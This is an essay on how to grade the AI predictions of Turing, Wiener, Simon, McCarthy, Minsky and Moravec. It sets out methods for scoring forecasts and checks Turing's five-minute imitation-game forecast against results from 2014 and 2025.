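# Grading the AI predictions of Turing, Wiener, Simon, McCarthy, Minsky and Moravec

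## Six pioneers and the AI they were predicting

Between 1948 and 1999, six founders of computing, cybernetics, artificial intelligence and robotics predicted what machines would be able to do. They were Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Many of their statements are dated predictions, which say that an ability will exist by a given year or within a given number of years. Others rank abilities by how hard they will be to build into a machine. The most ambitious concern human-level AI, a machine that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Writers on AI still argue over these forecasts because the forecasters knew the machines of their day as well as anyone, yet several of their best-known dates were wrong by decades.

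### The forecasters

Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician. In 1936 he described a universal machine, a single device that could carry out any computation given the right instructions, and from 1947 to 1952 he wrote and broadcast about whether such a machine could think. For most of those years he worked at Manchester University, whose engineers had built the first stored-program digital computer. According to the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, thinking machines were not part of the Manchester laboratory's official purpose, and Turing happily called himself a heretic. His 1950 paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation.

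Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked during the Second World War on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving planes. That work led to *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote about automated factories and machines that learn until his death. He was outside the AI field itself. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep their distance from Wiener's circle. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind*, treats cybernetics as an interlude that had reached an impasse before Simon's group began its work.

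Simon (1916–2001) came to computers from the study of organisations and economics. He argued that people never weigh every alternative, because they have limited time and information. This Could Be Important's *Herbert Simon* traces his 1978 Nobel prize in economics to this principle of bounded rationality. In 1952, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he met Allen Newell (1927–1992), who had left graduate study in mathematics at Princeton after a year. They and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw wrote some of the first AI programs, and Newell joined Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. On November 14, 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to management. The speech contained four ten-year predictions that people still quote. Simon and Newell (1958) published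 it in *Heuristic Problem Solving* and described its content as a joint product, so Newell shares responsibility for the four predictions. Simon continued to make forecasts into the 1960s.

McCarthy (1927–2011) and Minsky (1927–2016) both trained as mathematicians. McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal, written with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College. He then created the programming language Lisp at MIT, and in 1963 he founded the Stanford AI project. His surviving remarks about the timing of AI date from those years to the late 1970s. Minsky stayed at MIT, where he and McCarthy had started an AI group, and made his best-known forecasts between 1961 and 1970.

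Moravec, born in 1948, was eight years old when Simon gave his speech. He studied computer vision under McCarthy at Stanford and made his career at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. He wrote his first forecast in 1974 and revised it in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Such forecasts were rare by then. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the field's old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

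### What the machines could do, and how

Simon's forecasts, and much of the AI of the 1950s and 1960s, rested on heuristic search. A chess player who tried to follow every possible line of play would never finish, and neither would someone who searched for a proof that way. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for picking the few lines worth following. The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1955 and 1956, looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) explains that the program started from known theorems and made new ones by combining, altering or breaking them up. Many operations were possible at each step, and the heuristics chose among them. Simon worked through the procedure by hand on December 15, 1955, and on August 9, 1956 a computer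 produced the first proof.

Chess had been Newell's original target, but the computers of 1955 had too little memory for his design; the machine he used at RAND held 4,000 words. The chess program that he, Shaw and Simon finished in 1958 copied the selective way people search, and it never did remarkably well. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts this humanlike search with later programs such as Deep Thought, which made up for thin chess knowledge with massive computing power. IBM also had a full chess program in 1958, by Alex Bernstein. It "played atrociously", according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

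In his 1957 speech, Simon told operations researchers that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", though he warned that successful examples were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his short list of evidence. One program learned to tell pictures of the letter O from pictures of the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music, which Simon believed used Palestrina's counterpoint.

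The learning he mentioned was real but narrow. In 1950 Turing had proposed programming some abilities directly and teaching others to a simple "child machine", and he advised trying both. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM was an early working example of learning. It scored each board position and adjusted its scoring formula from experience, until it could beat Robert Nealey, a Connecticut champion. Artificial neural networks, which learn by changing the strength of connections between simple units, were much further behind. Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulated networks had at best a few thousand neurons, while the brain was then thought to have about ten billion. In the passage, which Muehlhauser quotes, he expected nothing very spectacular from these networks for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He expected remarkable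 advances from heuristic programming over the same period.

Wiener started from feedback control. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. It needs no chain of reasoning or search. Laird and Rosenbloom mention another example from RAND in the early 1950s, where Merrill Flood was building mechanical turtles, small robots that rolled around and looked for a power outlet when their batteries ran low. A feedback controller connected to a computer can run a machine tool or a production line, which is why Wiener wrote so much about factories.

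All of this ran on very slow hardware. The IBM 704, one of the largest computers of the 1950s, delivered a fraction of one MIPS (a million instructions per second), and the PDP-10, which AI laboratories relied on for most of the 1970s, delivered just under one. Moravec calculated that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs barely increased. Results outside games and logic were poor. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text. *Life* magazine presented Shakey, a wheeled robot, as the first electronic person in 1970, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

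McCarthy and his student Moravec disagreed about what AI was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's own attempts at stereoscopic vision had convinced him in the early 1970s that the PDP-10 was far too weak even for that, so he based his forecast on hardware. The 1998 version of his calculation starts with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS. He then extended the historical fall in the price of computing until a cheap machine reached that figure.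 The resulting date for hardware is a forecast of intelligence only if someone has written suitable programs by then. Moravec expected the programs to follow because, in his experience, robots had improved whenever researchers got faster computers.

### When an ability arrives, and how hard it is

A forecaster can be wrong about dates and also about which abilities will come easily to machines, so each needs a separate grade. A difficulty ordering ranks abilities from easiest to hardest for machines. Some forecasters state one outright, and others imply one through the dates they give.

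A hypothetical engineer in 1960 predicts that a computer will be chess champion by 1970 and that a program will reliably tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs by 1975. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs mastered the photographs only in the 2010s. Both of her dates are decades too early, but she has the order right. If she had instead predicted 1997 for chess and 1965 for the photographs, because any three-year-old can tell a cat from a dog, she would have been exactly right about the chess date but wrong about which task is harder for a machine.

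Mistakes about difficulty tend to produce mistakes about dates. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, reported that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s saw great chess playing as a way into "the core of human intellectual behavior". Anyone who believes that will count progress at chess as progress towards everything else, and will set dates accordingly. Moravec thought the founders had gone wrong in much this way. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), he called it a giant mistake to expect full intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", because most of what people do well is unconscious. But judging difficulty correctly is not enough to predict a date. Moravec could be right that perception is the hard part and still misjudge how fast computing would get cheaper.

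### Two uses of the record

Writers today draw opposite conclusions from these forecasts. Some treat them as the start of a long run of hype. Muehlhauser sets out the general argument that AI has been repeatedly exaggerated, so today's projections are likely to be too optimistic as well. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists forecasts by Simon, Minsky, Moravec and others and marks each one as falsified or still open, though one entry is a magazine quotation that Minsky denied giving. Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, cites Simon and Minsky among advocates whose bold claims moved money and redirected careers, and led to heavy losses when they fell short. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a Stanford professor who said in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to computers in English.

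Other comparisons with the past are narrower. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, looks for both similarities and differences between the current boom in large language models and the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an imaginary dialogue with Moravec to argue against deriving dates for AGI from the brain's computing power.

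The other reading is that the founders were right about what would happen but expected it too soon. Simon held this view himself. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In their correspondence, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that he conceded he was off by a factor of four, with forty years needed instead of ten, and credits him with foreseeing what computers would become capable of.

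Moravec said something similar at 77. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, he thinks AI is broadly on the track he predicted and will not take much longer. He also admits that he was seriously wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for particular functions, and that he did not foresee neural networks that develop their abilities from data.

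Whether "right in substance" is fair depends partly on what counts as the same event. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program that searched as people do, but Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and its builders had not designed it to think like a person. Simon's prediction came true thirty years late if all that matters is that a computer became champion, but it may not count as right if the theory of thinking behind it matters too. The hype argument holds only if today's forecasters share whatever led the founders astray and the famous quotations are typical of their time. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention the pace of progress.

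In April 2020, two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT, the blog Conversable Economist took a position between the two camps. It argued that the failure of optimistic predictions from 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded, but that the most imaginative experts may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties. It also said that computers remained "a considerable distance" from the range of problems Simon had foreseen for them.

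## How to select a prediction, check it and score it

Both readings of the founders' record depend on which forecasts a writer quotes. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found the same problem in most arguments about forecasting ten or more years ahead. People list a few old forecasts that look prescient to argue that it works, or a few that failed badly to argue that it is hopeless. Grading a person fairly means collecting their predictions, checking that they made them, reading each one in context, turning its wording into a test, dating the event and calculating a score.

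### Collecting the predictions

Writers repeat striking predictions and forget cautious ones, so a grader who starts from famous quotations will make almost any forecaster look reckless. It is better to search everything the person published and record every prediction before looking up which ones came true. The research firm Arb did something close to this for the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It gathered 475 files of their books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them with pattern-matching software and by hand. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose these three because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, so nobody could have picked them for their lucky guesses.

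A thorough search for predictions does not correct for bias in the choice of people. Muehlhauser points out that a computer scientist who expected slow progress in 1960 had little reason to publish a date, and so may be missing from the record. He also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts of human-level AI in one collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Searchers with different contacts might have found different forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded well-known futurists in 2022, tried to avoid this problem by taking names from a Wikipedia list, and found that everyone he graded from it had a poor record. He then added some better forecasters from memory for contrast, but warned that this could have introduced other biases.

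### Checking the source and its context

The best evidence that someone made a prediction is their own book or paper. A recording or transcript of a talk is nearly as good. A journalist's quotation is weaker, and a recollection from years later is the weakest, even when it is the forecaster's own.

Muehlhauser's study is a good model for this step. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, tracked down the original sources of many published predictions, and often found that the histories and the originals disagreed. He assembled the evidence against the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied in this way. He also looked for early appearances of McCarthy's remark that AI would take "five to 500 years" and found none before 1977, so the remark is poor evidence of what McCarthy expected in the 1960s.

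Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distrust recollections because people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. They therefore grade only what a person wrote at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, later maintained that he had never called its goals impossible. Armstrong and his co-authors disregarded this claim and graded his 1965 paper, which strongly suggested that progress had a limit.

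The grader should keep a disputed quotation in the record but leave it out of the main score. The grader can then recalculate the score with the quotation included and report whether it changes much.

A genuine quotation can mislead when read out of context. Simon's much-repeated sentence about machines doing any human work within twenty years comes just before a list of jobs he expected people to keep. Muehlhauser noticed that Dreyfus often called a task impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages showed he meant a computer programmed with the AI techniques of his day. A grader who missed this would mark him wrong for a claim he didn't make. Luu describes how admirers also credit people with predictions they never made. They credit Buckminster Fuller, the designer associated with the geodesic dome, with predicting Bitcoin because he said in an interview that a future accounting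 system would base wealth on energy. The system he went on to describe is nothing like Bitcoin.

### Sorting predictions by type

Some statements about the future of AI contain no date to test. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes: a named milestone will arrive by a certain date.
- Scenarios: if some condition holds, a certain result will follow. One of their examples is that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
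- Plans: a particular course of action will achieve its goal.
- Issues and metastatements: an approach has a particular problem, or the whole field has some general feature. Claims that AI is impossible belong here.

The types overlap. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal is classed as a plan, but it also had a deadline, since ten people were to make a significant advance on at least one problem in a single summer. Graders can judge a prediction's timing only if the prediction gives a date or a number of years, but an undated scenario or impossibility claim can still be right or wrong.

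Armstrong and colleagues also record how the forecaster reached the prediction. They list six methods: models of cause and effect, extrapolation of a trend without a causal explanation, comparison with a group of similar cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many forecasts mix several methods, as Moravec's did when he combined a trend in hardware prices with his own judgement that suitable programs would follow. If such a forecast fails, it helps to know whether the trend or the judgement was wrong.

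### Turning the wording into a test

A resolution criterion is the observable event that settles whether a prediction came true. Before writing one, the grader splits compound claims into separate predictions. For example, a forecast that machines will play championship chess and write admired novels by 1980 contains two predictions, and one may come true decades before the other. Armstrong and colleagues divided a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil into 172 statements.

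Old long-range forecasts are often too vague to grade against a single criterion. Open Philanthropy's examples include a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this could have come true in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts of the period were for "reliable" weather forecasts and "high-IQ machines", with no criteria for recognising either.

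A grader can handle a vague forecast by writing two criteria, one for the most demanding reading that the wording fairly allows and one for the least demanding. For the data store, the lenient criterion could be thousands of users, and the strict one could be a large part of the public. If both readings give the same result, the vagueness doesn't affect the grade. If they disagree, the grader reports both results, because choosing one would hide the disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a grader can easily stretch the claims of forecasters they dislike and narrow the claims of those they admire. The philosopher Schopenhauer described this tactic in a satirical guide to winning arguments, which advised stretching an opponent's claim as far as possible and narrowing one's own.

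A grader also has to decide how to treat hedged predictions. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They rewrote "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a plain statement that the technology would exist. Luu refuses to grade a claim that something "may well" happen, since no outcome could prove it false. Removing hedges is reasonable in a study of which technologies arrived, but unfair in a study of a person's judgement, because it makes a cautious forecaster look confident. Hedged statements by the founders of AI are better kept on a separate list.

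Kurzweil's record shows how much the grade can depend on the grader. When nine volunteers assessed his 1999 predictions for 2009, 27% of their marks were "true" and 15% "weakly true", a total of 42%, and they allowed him until 2011. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions exactly as written and passed 4 out of 59, or 7%. The lists differ, so strictness explains only part of the gap.

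Asimov's results allow a cleaner comparison because the predictions stay the same. Arb marked 23 of them correct, 29 incorrect and 14 "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky leaves out the 14 and reports 44% correct. Luu objects that near misses are still misses. Counting all 14 as incorrect lowers the figure to 35%, while counting them all as correct raises it to 56%.

### Dating the event

The arrival of an invention can mean a laboratory demonstration, a product on sale or use by most people. Kott and Perconti decided in advance to count a technology as existing once a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any country. They did not require use in battle, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. They also point out that a forecaster may mean a component, a finished system or the benefit to users, and these can arrive years apart. For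 example, "a computer can translate speech" comes true once a working system exists, but "travellers will no longer need interpreters" requires wide use.

The grader must also check that the prediction is about when something will first arrive. A follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated nearly every forecast as if it were. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but the study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

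"Within ten years" sets a deadline, so the prediction is true if the event happens in the fourth year. "In ten years' time" names a moment, so the prediction can also be wrong because the event came too soon. Both give a number of years to compare with the outcome. The period starts on the day the person made the prediction, which for Simon's four predictions is the day of his speech in November 1957, not its publication in 1958.

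### The timing ratio

The timing ratio is the number of years an ability actually took, divided by the number of years predicted:

timing ratio = actual years / predicted years

A ratio of 1 means the predicted date was exactly right. A ratio above 1 means the date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late.

Suppose an engineer predicts in 1960 that a machine will do some task in 10 years, and the first such machine appears in 2000, 40 years later. Her ratio of actual to predicted time is 40/10 = 4. Her colleague expects a different machine to take 40 years, and it takes 10, so his ratio is 10/40 = 0.25. Each was wrong by a factor of four, but her ratio is 3 away from the perfect score of 1 and his is 0.75 away. The average of the two ratios is about 2.1, as if the pair had been too optimistic overall.

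Taking the logarithm to base 2 removes this distortion:

log error = log2(actual years / predicted years)

The logarithm counts doublings. Going from 10 years to 40 takes two doublings, so the engineer's log error is 2, and her colleague's is −2. The average is 0, which correctly shows that the pair had no overall bias in either direction. To find the typical size of their errors, the grader drops the minus signs before averaging, which gives 2, or a factor of four.

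| Invented case | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date too early | 10 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Date too late | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Long forecast, also 30 years out | 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| Made in 1970, still open in 2026 | 20 | at least 56 | at least 2.8 | at least 1.49 |

The 50-year and 10-year forecasts in the table both missed by 30 years, but the 50-year forecast's error was much smaller in proportion to its length. Someone who used the 10-year forecast to plan a career would have waited four times as long as expected. Fye and colleagues used a proportional rule in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted time, so a 10-year forecast had to come true between year 7 and year 13. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, and 14% of longer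 ones did. This rule fails a 10-year forecast equally whether the event comes in year 14 or year 40, while the timing ratio distinguishes the two.

### Open, undated and repeated predictions

If the event has not happened, the prediction is open and only a minimum for its timing ratio is known. The invented 1970 forecast in the table allowed 20 years, and 56 had passed by December 2026, so the grader should write "at least 2.8". The ratio will keep growing until the machine appears. Leaving such cases out would make the forecaster look too accurate by discarding the worst misses, and so would treating the minimum as the final figure. The median can often still be calculated when the average cannot. For example, if three ratios are 1.2, 2 and "at least 2.8", the median is 2 however long the last event takes. A minimum below 1 means only that the deadline has not arrived. The same prediction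 might also have come true after 40 years on a lenient reading but still be open on a strict one.

Undated predictions have no timing ratio. Arb filled in missing dates with the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. That is tolerable for counting hits over half a century, but a timing ratio calculated this way would depend on a number the forecaster never gave. A phrase such as "within a generation" does limit the time, to something like 20 to 35 years, so the grader can calculate the ratio for both ends of that range.

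If someone gives the same date in three lectures, that counts as one prediction, made in the first lecture, while a new date counts as a new prediction. The British mathematician I. J. Good, whose statements Muehlhauser collected, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for an explosion of machine intelligence, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994. A fair method includes every date, because scoring only the last would reward him for moving it and scoring only the first would ignore what he had learned. It averages the errors on each claim before averaging across claims, so that a topic someone predicts often does not dominate the total.

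### Probabilities and ranges

Modern forecasting studies often use the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, a 2025 paper, names two qualities that the score rewards. One is calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The other is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

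The Brier score needs a probability, and the founders of AI seldom gave one. A failed prediction by Simon scores 1 if his "will" means 100%, but 0.49 if it means 70%, so the score would depend on the grader's guess about his confidence. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer rejects the Brier score for old predictions of this kind and keeps a simple scale of right, near miss and wrong.

Words express a forecaster's confidence less clearly than numbers do. Open Philanthropy repeats a story that American military chiefs told President Kennedy the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Uncertainty about how confident the forecasters were also divides people who have studied *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts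 were accurate. Muehlhauser took the two men to be 90–95% confident and judged them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks 45% is respectable for interesting predictions, and he distinguishes how often forecasters were right from whether they knew how often they would be wrong.

Some forecasters gave a range of years, which allows a partial test of confidence. Coverage records whether the event fell inside the range. Width is the later limit divided by the earlier one. Both matter because anyone can achieve perfect coverage with a wide enough range. Good's full estimate in 1959 for a machine that could take over the design of better machines was "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", on the condition that someone built it within a century. That range runs from about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, and its width is 2.25. It was a bold range, and it missed, because no such machine existed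 in 1989. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" has a width of 100. Counted from 1977, it runs until 2477, so it could hardly fail and deserves little credit for coverage.

When an event falls outside a range, the grader can measure the miss from the nearer end. If the range was 10 to 30 years and the event took 60, the ratio is 60/30, or 2. Measuring from a midpoint is fair only if the forecaster gave one. Good named 20 years as his central guess, but McCarthy didn't single out a year in his remark.

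### Checking the grader

Graders know what happened later, and they usually know who made the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues recommend hiding the author's name. If the quotation is too famous for that, they recommend imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber and checking whether the grade would change.

Using several graders helps if someone combines their marks properly. Kott and Perconti had ten senior Army scientists grade independently and let each skip subjects outside their expertise. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing grade, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. Luu criticises the simpler method of adding up all the votes. In a later exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12% of the votes were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average mark that rounded to "true". The 12% measures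 the graders' opinions and gives little indication of how many predictions came true.

A count of hits also needs a measure of difficulty, since a forecaster can raise the count by predicting the obvious. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Heinlein got 32% of his resolved predictions right overall but only 1 of 17 at the two hardest levels. Asimov did slightly better on his hard predictions than on his predictions overall.

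Other people should be able to repeat whatever method is used. Arb's scoring sheet gives each claim word for word, with the year of the prediction, the target year, any date the graders filled in, the grade, the difficulty and notes on the decision. The firm offered readers five dollars for every cell they corrected. Spicer gave one of Asimov's articles to a language model and asked it to find and grade the predictions. Its grades matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found.

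## Turing's dated predictions

Turing gave two dates for machines that could pass as human in typed conversation. In a 1950 paper, he expected a limited success in about fifty years. On BBC radio in January 1952, he said a much harder version would take at least a hundred years. Writers who quote only the earlier statement often treat it as his forecast for the whole Turing test, which makes him look more optimistic than he was.

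### The game and the 1950 forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* began with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

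Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". His predictions about storage, the five-minute test and the change of opinion could each turn out right or wrong separately, and all three cover the same fifty years.

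An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so a perfect imitation would win 50% of the games. The threshold in Turing's forecast is 30%. He presented the forecast as a conjecture and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. He said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

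The Manchester computer of 1950 could store about 165,000 binary digits, so Turing's figure was roughly 6,000 times as large. He based it on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he preferred the low end. He thought the brain used most of this to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking, so he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9.

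He then worked out how long it would take to fill that much storage by hand. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he concluded that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years = 1.095 × 10^9 digits

Turing's estimate of sixty workers is right if they work every day for fifty years. With 250 working days a year, they would write only 7.5 × 10^8 digits, and the job would need eighty people. He also assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The calculation doesn't support his date, because he took the fifty years as given and worked out the number of workers. Six hundred people could have done the same work in five years. He used the result to argue that teaching a child machine would be faster. That approach is closer to how engineers build language models, which acquire most of their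 abilities by learning to predict text.

The hardware arrived in time. According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), personal computers with 10^9 bits of main memory became common around 2000, and larger computers had that much earlier. Whether 10^9 bits are enough to play the game is harder to settle. One model that has since passed a five-minute test, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each they take up

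405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits would still leave it about 1,600 times too large. These sizes set only an upper limit on what the game requires, since a smaller program might also succeed. A chatbot that relies on stock phrases may well fit into 10^9 bits, and one of those fooled ten judges in 2014. Turing's choice of the low end for the brain has also aged badly. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray put its capacity in 1999 at no more than 10^14 bytes. That limit is 8 × 10^14 bits, close to the top of the range Turing had in front of him.

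Turing was much less accurate about speed. He thought computers probably did not need to become any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10^11 operations in total, to produce each word or piece of a word. At a thousand operations a second, a typical rate for a computer in 1950, that would take about 26 years.

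### Results of the five-minute test

No program met the forecast in 2000. A year before the deadline, Gray thought machines were still a long way from passing and saw nothing in current software that would let them pass within a decade. The best result by 2009 came from Elbot, a chatbot that had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, or 25%. It needed one more to reach the forecast's threshold.

*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) points out that five minutes of limited conversation is a much simpler test than the full game, and suggests that Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA arguably met the forecast in the 1960s, decades early. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions and adding stock phrases. If it counts from 1966, the timing ratio is 16/50, or 0.32. But researchers at UC San Diego included ELIZA in a controlled test in the 2020s, and interrogators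 took it for the human only about 23% of the time, so they were right about 77% of the time. People in 1966 had never met a chatbot and may have been easier to fool, but that possibility is not enough to credit ELIZA with a pass.

The earliest event with a real claim to fulfilling Turing's prediction was a contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges held five-minute text conversations with people and with chatbots, Slate (2014) reported. The judges included a politician and an actor from the comedy *Red Dwarf*, according to *The importance of being Eugene* (2014). One of the five chatbots, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, and its developers had worked especially hard on his personality and life history. It fooled 10 of the 30 judges, or 33%. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who ran the contest with Huma Shah, announced that a machine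 had passed the Turing test.

Two critics objected that Warwick had misread the 1950 paper. Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, pointed out that Turing had predicted the 30% figure but never made it the condition for passing. The philosopher Jack Copeland made the same objection in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, but he thought the contest had fulfilled the prediction and that Turing could be forgiven for being a few years out.

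The 2014 result can be used to grade the forecast, but it is weak evidence. With only thirty judges, the 95% confidence interval for the share fooled runs from about 19% to 51%, so a repeat could easily have fallen short of the forecast. The judges also included a politician and a television actor, who were not picked to represent the average interrogator. The childish persona is less of a problem than it seems, because Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to appear human. Playing a foreign child who knows little and makes mistakes in English is such a trick, though it also discourages judges from asking difficult questions.

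The evidence from 2025 is much better. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran the three-player game with nearly 500 people, some undergraduates and others recruited online. They first reported the results in 2025 and later published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the procedure. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes judged which was human. The researchers prompted the models to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

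| Program | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The threshold in Turing's forecast is much lower than the 73% that news coverage concentrated on. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both exceeded Turing's threshold even without a persona, so the result does not depend on the researchers' skill at writing prompts. The models could still pass as human in a separate replication that allowed fifteen minutes.

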